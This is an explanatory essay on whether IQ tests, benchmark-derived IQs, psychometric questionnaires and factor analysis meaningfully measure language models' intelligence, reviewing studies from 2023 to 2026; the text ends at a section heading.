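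The choice of test matters even more. On the Wechsler subtests, GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for visual reasoning. On Tracking AI it scored 95 and 64. All these scores are on a scale with an average of 100. OpenAI updated GPT-4o during this period, but that is unlikely to account for much of the spread, since the highest and lowest scores, 92 points apart, are both from the Wechsler test.

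### IQs calculated from benchmarks

Some published "IQs" don't come from an IQ test at all. The website AI IQ, created by the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, estimates IQs for more than 50 models from their results on 12 existing benchmarks. As VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* explains, it sorts the benchmarks into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, and takes the plain average of the four:

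IQ = ¼ (IQ_abstract + IQ_maths + IQ_programming + IQ_academic)

Most of the judgement goes into an earlier step, where the site uses a hand-drawn curve for each benchmark to convert the percentage of correct answers into an IQ. The curves level off sooner for benchmarks that are easy or likely to be contaminated, so a high score on them adds less. A model needs results in at least two of the four areas, and missing results lower its IQ, so a low IQ may be partly due to tests that nobody has run.

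In mid-May 2026 the site gave GPT-5.5 an IQ of about 136, Claude Opus 4.7 about 132, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 131, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 129. The leading Chinese models scored between about 112 and 118. The site put GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of October 2023, at about 75.

GPT-5.5's IQ of 136 reflects Shea's view of how impressive each benchmark score is, whereas a person's IQ reflects their rank among test-takers. If Shea redrew the mathematics curves to give every model 20 more points in that subject, each model's IQ would rise by 5 without any of them answering another question correctly. The site shows the shape of each curve but not the raw data or exact calculations, so outsiders cannot check whether the curves are reasonable.

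AI IQ may still put models in a sensible order. One business strategist told VentureBeat's readers that the chart matched his own experience, and buyers may find one number easier to use than 12 tables. Critics reply that models' abilities are too uneven for one number to describe. The same disagreement would arise if the score were labelled "points", because the ranking would be the same. Labelling it IQ adds a comparison with people that the method doesn't support.

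The curves also need regular updates. The abstract-reasoning score comes entirely from two of the 12 benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are collections of coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, so the abstract-reasoning score can hardly rise further until Shea adds harder puzzles.

### The abilities of a well-educated adult

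*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a fixed standard instead of ranking them against a population. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use in many ways, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, each weighted at 10%. McGrew, the historian of that theory, is a co-author.

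| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

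Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with their own tasks. To test long-term memory, for example, an assessor might ask the model about the main conflict in a film it watched the previous weekend. GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of task and on the memory retrieval tasks that test whether a model invents facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and the total depends heavily on that choice. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. It would seem nearly complete to someone who cared mainly about schoolwork, but not to someone who wanted an assistant that learns on the job. Psychologists also disagree about how many broad abilities there are, so using ten is a choice too.

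A model also can't make up for a weakness by being exceptionally good at something else. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a model that refutes an 87-year-old conjecture would score no higher in that subject. The definition concerns what educated adults can ordinarily do, so the score doesn't measure how far a model exceeds them.

The scores are less repeatable than the exact percentages suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their framework as a collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand with the best tests available at the time, rather than a fixed set of questions. Two assessors could therefore choose different questions and reach different totals. Some of GPT-4's zeros also mean something different from GPT-5's, because GPT-4 could not receive pictures or sound. Its zeros for vision and hearing reflect that lack of input more than failed attempts.

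### Where human norms run out

Many of the scores in this section lie near the top of the IQ scale, where there are very few people to compare a model with. *IQ Levels Chart* (Langtree, 2014) puts about 0.13% of people in the highest grade, which starts at 144. In a norm sample of 2,000 people, that is about three. Chance could easily make it none or six, which would shift the boundary between an IQ of 140 and one of 145. Each score is also compared with only one age group at a time, and in a group of 200 people the expected number above 145 is about 0.3.

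CryptoSlate described GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 150 as higher than that of 99.96% of people. A sample of 2,000 people would contain about one who scored that high, and a test publisher would have to test about 75,000 to find 30. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* puts the limit of the Wechsler tests at about 155, even with extended norms.

The tests also run out of harder questions. The longest string in the Wechsler forward-digits task has nine digits. All ten models in the 2024 study repeated it correctly, as do about 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29, so the test can't show whether any of the models could have repeated ten digits or a thousand. Gemini 1.5 Flash got the highest possible mark on Wechsler's digit tasks, but on the AIQ's longer strings it chose the right copy only 67% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time.

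There is a similar limit at the bottom. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus all had visual scores of 50, and nearly all their visual subtest scores were at or near the minimum. If one model was much worse than the others, the test could barely have measured the difference.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built the AIQ to get past these limits, but it is already reaching limits of its own. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 100% on all four of its memory subtests. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues recommend replacing the questions regularly and resetting the scale against a reference model, which removes the human ceiling because the comparison no longer involves people. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference. The odds that Gemini 3.1 Pro answers a question correctly are about 52 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a question that the older model gets right half the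 time, the newer one would be right about 98% of the time.

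## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A psychologist can infer a good deal about a person from a working-memory score of 150 on the Wechsler test. GPT-4o also scored 150, but the same inferences hold for it only if the test measures the same thing in models as in people. *Can Machine Intelligence be Measured in the Same Way as Human Intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) examines the assumption that a program that solves human intelligence problems has human-level intelligence. The 960-line Perl program is a counterexample, since it scored above 100 on some IQ tests but could do nothing else.

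*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's scores on human tests to the reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead, because a robot has no pulse. Similarly, a model that takes an IQ test will get a score whether or not it has the trait that the test measures in people.

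Sühr and colleagues base their argument on how psychologists make tests. The designers write questions that they expect to reflect a trait, give them to a sample of people, and keep the questions whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. Like the norms for an IQ score, the result applies to people like those in the sample, and a language model is not one of them. The questions may relate to the trait differently in a model, or the model may not have the trait at all. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the idea of anxiety, for instance, may be meaningless when applied to a model.

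### Same ability, same scores

Psychologists can check whether a test works in the same way for two groups. They look for measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A simple equation for the score X on one question shows how this can fail:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait. The loading λ is how much the score rises for each extra unit of the trait, α is the average score of test-takers for whom ξ is zero, and ε covers everything else, such as luck. If F is the distribution of scores and g is the group, measurement invariance requires that

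F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

If you know someone's level of the trait, learning which group they belong to should not change the score you expect. Groups can still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes from the trait. A memorised answer breaks this condition, because a model that has seen the answer gets the question right however well or badly it reasons. For that model, α is high and λ is zero.

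In the digit-span task, people repeat digits from memory, but a model can reread them in its prompt, so the condition may fail even if the model has memorised no answers. Suppose people can repeat as many digits as they can hold in memory, give or take a small error, so that α = 0 and λ = 1. A model that rereads its prompt can repeat all nine digits of the longest Wechsler string whatever its memory, so α = 9 and λ = 0.

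| Digits the test-taker can hold in memory | Person's expected score | Model's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |

A person who scores 9 can probably hold nine digits in memory, but a model with the same score could have any of the memories in the table. People's scores would be just as ambiguous if they were given a card with the digits written on it.

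The digit-span score shows that the model can copy nine digits accurately. Whether the input counts as the model's memory, which would give it an enormous digit span, is partly a choice of words. But further conclusions that would be reasonable for a person may not hold for the model. For example, people with good working memories tend to reason well, so a high score is some evidence of good reasoning, but not if the person read the digits off a card.

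### Personality and attitude questionnaires

Researchers have mostly run these checks on personality questionnaires. Average scores are a poor guide there, because a model can match the human average without having a personality. Such questionnaires reverse the scoring of some statements, so agreeing with "I am talkative" raises a trait score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. If half the statements are reversed, a model that picks 4 on a five-point scale for every statement gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. In one reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, people averaged between 2.89 and 3.66 on the five traits.

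The loadings are more informative. Sühr and colleagues took the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only about 6%. They had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answer to each of them never changed.

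This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human loading describes differences between 470 people, whereas GPT-4's describes differences between 100 runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes in their answers might not follow the pattern found across people either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They also report that varying the answers in other ways, such as by telling the model to play different characters, did not produce measurement invariance.

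*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises several other failures. In a 2023 study, three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. The answers still scored well on some of the usual checks of a questionnaire's consistency. In another study, as models worked through more questions, their answers drifted towards socially desirable ones by up to 1.2 standard deviations. More capable models drifted further, which is a problem even for people who only want to compare models.

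Models can also differ from each other in how they answer. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had several models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as if they were particular people. In five comparisons between pairs of models, 17 to 22 of the items had significantly different loadings.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked whether models' questionnaire scores match their behaviour. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a realistic task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women; for racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving house; and for morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

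Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores had weak positive or even negative correlations with the models' behaviour in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, yet its reference letters for women used many words like "warm" and "generous", which Jung and colleagues count as stereotyped language. They suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers the model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

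Reversing the order of the answer options also changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. But with only 17 models, all the correlations are uncertain. By the usual standard, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be distinguished from zero. Jung and colleagues also tried only one task for each trait, so a different task might have matched the questionnaire better.

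### The same questions in other languages

Questions with right and wrong answers can also end up measuring something different. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on two translated benchmarks, MGSM (250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and a version of MMLU in seven languages. They used item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

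Models do worse in some languages than in others, so most questions become harder when translated into Swahili. Dhar and colleagues looked for questions whose difficulty changed by more or less than this overall shift. They aligned the difficulty scales for English and each other language using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable, then tested the rest. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions had shifted significantly in difficulty. In Swahili, the figures were 63% for MGSM and 69% for MMLU.

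If a model had an even chance of answering a question correctly, translation changed that chance by about 22 percentage points on average across both benchmarks, and by about 38 points for the questions with significant shifts.

The models' rankings were more stable across languages than the individual questions were. Dhar and colleagues used results in one language to choose the most informative half of the questions, and ranked models on those questions in another language. With their simplest method, these rankings typically correlated with the full benchmark's at 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for MMLU. Many shifting questions may therefore be acceptable to someone who only wants to know which model is better, but not to someone who wants to say what a particular score means.

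The experiment compared languages, not people and machines. Every model had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. But if translating a question changes its difficulty for the same models, its difficulty may also differ between a person and a model of equal ability.

### Questions like those in IQ tests

None of these studies used IQ questions. A direct check would be to give the same questions to many people and many models, and compare how each question functions in the two groups. Such studies are hard to find. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, calls the possibility of placing people and models on one scale with item response theory "largely untapped".

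There is some indirect evidence on whether the same questions are hard for people and models. If they aren't, the questions are unlikely to measure the same ability in the same way in both. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 answered college algebra questions many times, and the difficulties estimated from its answers correlated at 0.87 with the difficulties for people. Estimates from 50 people were about as good. The correlation was only 0.78 for GPT-4, the stronger model.

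*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found much less agreement. On most of the datasets it examined, the difficulty of questions for models had little or no positive correlation with human measures of difficulty. The subject of the questions may explain some of the conflict. A harder algebra problem usually needs more steps, whoever solves it, but a question about an obscure fact may be hard for people and easy for a model that has read about it.

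Even when models rank questions by difficulty in roughly the same order as humans, they may misjudge how difficult the questions are. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use models as stand-ins for students. In one, the typical error was 1.90, though the questions' difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. In another, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam.

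The closest thing to a check on IQ questions uses Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a three-by-three grid. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models a picture version and a text-symbol version. It argues that both measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, because this ability by definition does not depend on whether a problem comes as pictures or text.

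But a definition cannot settle what a particular set of questions measures. People in earlier research averaged 81% on the picture version, while nine people who took a multiple-choice text version averaged 43%. This gap doesn't prove that the two versions measure different abilities, because the questions and the people were different and nine is a very small group. Reading rows of symbols may put a heavy load on people's memory. If so, the text version would partly be a memory test for people, but it might not be one for a model that can reread its input.

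Models may also reach a right answer in a way the test's designers did not intend. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls AI a form of "alien intelligence". According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and wants them to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

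In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a 2025 lecture, Mitchell gives the example of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A board of investigators declared his abilities genuine in 1904. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had shown that Hans succeeded only when the person asking knew the answer and stood where the horse could see them. Hans had been watching people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping. Testers don't need to rule out such cues with an adult, because a person who answers 12 when asked for 5 + 7 has almost certainly added the numbers.

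Mitchell's group looked for similar shortcuts in ConceptARC, a collection of fairly simple coloured-grid puzzles. They asked people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve each puzzle and state the rule they had used. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the other 30% of the models' correct answers, the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples in an unintended way. Counting correct grids would therefore overstate how often the models had grasped the idea being tested. People and models may not have stated the rule they really used, so these figures are only a rough guide to how they solved the puzzles. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

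### A web of expected relations

Even if a reasoning test behaves consistently across a large group of models, researchers still need a reason to call the trait it measures "reasoning". In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers first write down a nomological network, the relations they expect between the trait and other things they can measure. In people, for example, a reasoning test should correlate with tests of working memory but only weakly with tests of emotional intelligence. If the results don't fit these expectations, the test or the theory needs to change.

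*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends the same for language models. Researchers would begin with a theory, such as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, and list the narrow tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a series or drawing a logical conclusion. They would build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task. Then they would combine the task results into a reasoning score, give the tests to many models, and check whether reasoning relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. Models are easier to test this way than people, who get tired of taking tests.

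GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 for working memory on the Wechsler test, far above the human average. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 2 of the 10 points for working memory that they would give a well-educated adult. These were different versions of the model, but that can hardly explain the gap. The two assessments used different tasks under the same name, so at least one of them is misleading to anyone who assumes it measures what its name says.

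When results conflict with the network, the conflict alone doesn't show whether the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because people who build AI benchmarks are only beginning to adopt psychologists' methods for checking them. Digit span is suspect, for example, because a model could pass it without remembering anything. But the theory could also be wrong, since Cattell-Horn-Carroll describes human minds, and working memory and reasoning may not be correlated in machines. Freiesleben still recommends starting from the human theory, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person.

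Correlations between benchmarks can also be misleading. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose creators say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. All these benchmarks might instead reflect how much computing was used to train each model. To rule this out, the creators would need to make a prediction that could easily turn out wrong, such as which of two models trained with the same amount of computing would learn a new job faster.

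Some philosophers of psychology think correlations are not enough to show that a test is valid. Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the trait it is meant to measure exists and differences in that trait cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for now, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have so far mostly explained narrow behaviour, such as how a model adds two numbers.

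Sühr and colleagues are more hopeful about testing causes, because experimenters can change a model's training data or its input and run the test again. Psychologists can do much less of this with people. Experimenters could also block an open model's access to the earlier digits and see whether its digit span falls.

### Reasons to keep comparing models with people

People have good reasons for wanting to know how AI compares with them. They need to judge which jobs a model could take over and which risks it might pose, and they already have a feel for what humans can do. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) want to keep the comparison and improve it. One of them is Hernández-Orallo; he and Dowe had earlier argued that IQ tests were not for machines.

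They mainly object that "human level" often means the level of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or paid online participants. They instead estimate what share of the world's population could answer each question, using results from school tests and from ICAR, an open collection of cognitive-ability questions. They can then describe a model's result by how rare it would be among people.

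Saying that a model solves problems only one person in a hundred can solve requires much weaker assumptions than giving it an IQ. The statement holds even if the model solves the problems in a completely different way. It becomes doubtful only if it is extended to the other things such people are good at. METR's time horizons, which describe tasks by how long they take people, work in a similar way.

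The estimates for the whole world's population are less certain, because a language model makes them. Romero and colleagues give the model one group's success rate and details about that group, and ask it to predict the rate for another. They report that the best version had low errors when checked against groups with known results. But the Brazilian study found that models misjudged how difficult exam questions were for people, and nobody has tested the whole world's population to check the estimates.

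A score can also be useful if it predicts something, whatever it measures. A company choosing a model to fill in tax forms could rely on a reasoning test, without knowing whether the models reason, if models with higher scores made fewer mistakes on the forms. But the company would need evidence from models, because predictions that work for people may fail for models. In people, passing the bar exam is a fairly good sign that someone won't invent court cases. GPT-4 passed it too, and Sühr and colleagues point out that a US judge later sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases generated by AI. Tests that predict results from the demands of each task aim at prediction more directly.

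A few researchers report that human questionnaires already work well on models. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a survey about Amazon's product recommendations to 248 people and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, running it 500 times on each model. The survey asks whether the recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. Three of the models met all the usual criteria for validity. LLaMA-2 did not, mainly because its answers about future purchases were too inconsistent. They scored 0.41 on a common measure of consistency, for which the usual minimum is 0.70.

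The table shows how strongly usefulness and ease of use predicted the intention to buy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Ease of use | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Variation in intention explained by both | 18% | 44% | 20% | 37% | 60% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models' results are consistent with people's, because every relationship is positive and statistically significant. But ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness in people's results, while usefulness mattered more in the results from all four models. Anyone who used the models to decide how to improve the shop would probably prioritize usefulness when they should prioritize ease of use.

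Li and colleagues' method of collecting answers may also have made the models look more consistent than they are. They set the first answer in each run at random, then showed the model all its earlier answers before it gave the next one. A model that has just rated the recommendations highly will probably keep doing so because that continues the pattern. They also did not test for measurement invariance, that is, whether the loadings for people and models differ by more than chance. Their survey asks about attitudes, so even a good result would not show that an IQ test works on a machine.

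## Whether models have one general ability

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI models. They compare models only with one another, so they don't need human norms or human test questions.

Researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a subtest. They calculate how strongly benchmark scores correlate and use factor analysis to look for a general factor. The factor is strong if it accounts for most of the differences between the models' scores.

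### What the studies found

The best-known early study is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). The 2024 journal version starts with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After removing near-duplicates, Ilić and Gignac compared the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 50% they cite for people.

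Part of this difference comes from the tests. Some of the models' tests had thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck on scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. All 12 tests were also verbal or mathematical, and nine came from MMLU. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so a fairer comparison would show a much smaller gap.

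Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. Fitting that structure produced impossible results, including negative variances, so they settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

The researchers call the general factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Language models train on enormous amounts of text about the subjects in these tests, so a high score might be more like a well-taught pupil's exam result. The study could not settle the question because it had no good tests of unfamiliar problems. A general factor also doesn't imply a high level of ability, since other studies have reported one in dogs and deer.

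Later studies with newer models and other benchmarks found similar patterns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. It also gave ten models its own tests of reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility, and their average score correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks.

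However, scores on its picture puzzles, modelled on Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. This is odd, because such tests are among the best indicators of the general factor in people. But with ten models or fewer, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different fields. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means that a model that beats another on one benchmark has about a 77% chance of beating it on a second.

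### Krakauer's four periods

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

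Krakauer then divided the models into periods by release date. He left out the science benchmark for this comparison, which gave him 22 models.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance in the first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

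Krakauer's interpretation is that developers in 2023 were all building larger models and training them on more data, so every ability rose together, and that they then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through long chains of steps before answering.

Four models are far too few to show this. If you filled a four-by-four table of models and benchmarks with unrelated random numbers, the first component would typically account for around 60% of the variance. Four models can differ in only three independent ways, and chance usually makes one of these much larger than the others, so the 64% figure is about what noise would produce. Scores on the older benchmarks were also approaching the maximum, and Krakauer himself points out that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis.

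Krakauer acknowledges that the last period is too small to test statistically. In each period he could test, he found only one significant factor. His better evidence for a decline comes from all five benchmarks. On these, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods. But the fall came before the reasoning models, and each of those periods had only seven models with complete scores, so one or two unusual models could account for much of the change.

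After removing the general factor, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain in one area partly at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The general factor is the first component, which weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what is left after removing it must add up to about zero for each model. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive may still be informative. They include competition mathematics with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming.

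### Correlations without a common ability

Suppose a psychologist tested people aged 3 to 20 together and ignored their ages. Scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing would correlate strongly, because older participants do better at nearly everything. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people of the same age. Newer models also do better at nearly everything, but most studies of models don't correct for release date.

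The size of this effect follows from Spearman's product rule. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance in school mathematics scores and 72% of the variance in graduate science scores. If the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at

√0.47 × √0.72 ≈ 0.58

When Krakauer removed the time trend, the average correlation among the five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So time explains part of the general factor in these data, but not most of it. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have the same problem, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

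Many models on Hugging Face are also related to one another, because they are modified copies of a few originals or mixtures of several. Suppose one original is good at both history and algebra, another is bad at both, and developers publish 200 slightly altered versions of each. History and algebra scores will correlate very strongly across the 400 models, but the correlation could be due to chance, because there are only two independent cases.

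*PhyloLM* (2024) estimates how closely models are related from similarities in the text they produce, much as biologists build family trees from genes. Its estimates predicted about 48% of the variance in benchmark performance between models, which gives an idea of how much ancestry matters. Ilić and Gignac tried to deal with the problem by removing similar models, which made up 85% of their original sample, and their results were much the same in two larger samples. But they judged similarity partly by the models' names and sizes, so they could have missed models with different names that had learned from much the same text.

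Developers also choose what to improve. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all, much as a rich school gets good results in every subject by hiring good teachers for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

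Epoch AI's analysis found a general component that explained about half the variance and a second component that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

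Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models from 2024 and 2025 did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Claude models have since produced important mathematical results, but these fit either world, because outsiders don't know how much separate work Anthropic put into mathematics.

### Separating model size from ability

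Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so the general factor might mostly reflect size. Kearns (2025) argues that it does in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 sets of puzzles, with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between the puzzle sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict.

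Kearns's structured capabilities model builds size into the factor analysis by letting each ability fₖ depend partly on the number of parameters n:

fₖ = wₖ log n + uₖ

Here wₖ is how quickly the ability grows with size, and uₖ is whatever size does not explain. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for the fact that they level off near 100% and rarely fall below what guessing would give. If x is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing, the transformed score is essentially

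x′ = ln[(x − c)/(1 − x)]

On four-option questions, this makes a rise from 90% to 95% count nearly three times as much as a rise from 60% to 65%.

With the original scores and no adjustment for size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets shared. With changed scores and an adjustment for size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and reading tasks, the second on common sense and sarcasm, and the third on problems with many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by model size.

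Another result in the thesis undermines this conclusion. When Kearns transformed the scores without adjusting for size, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the transformation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. The three factors may not be separate abilities either. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so they could partly reflect whether the puzzles are easy, medium or hard.

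Finding several factors doesn't rule out a general one either. Kearns allows the factors to correlate, and the three largest all increase with model size, so a general factor could sit above them, as g does in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. With the effect of model size removed, the average correlation was still 0.48, about as high as the average between people's scores on different cognitive tests.

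Kearns also tested whether the structured model could predict scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis. It did better than a rival method on 12 of the 19 sets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible structures, using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the same leaderboard. The table shows how badly each structure fitted the correlations between questions, where lower is better, and how well it predicted answers held back from the analysis, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

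| Assumed structure | Misfit | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A separate factor for each benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general factor alongside benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The two structures that combine a general factor with narrower ones both predict answers and fit the correlations well. Unrelated factors fit the correlations worst but predict answers just as well, so good prediction alone is not evidence of a general ability. None of the structures fully explains the results, since some questions remain more closely related than the structures imply.

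Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rises very consistently with model size. Their measure of consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores. Kearns might take this as a sign that the factor is little more than size. A defender of the factor could reply that size may be one of the causes of general ability, so removing its effect would also remove part of what the researchers want to measure. Correlations can't settle this, but the factor clearly reflects more than size, which explained only about a quarter of its variance in Ilić and Gignac's sample.

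### Uneven abilities

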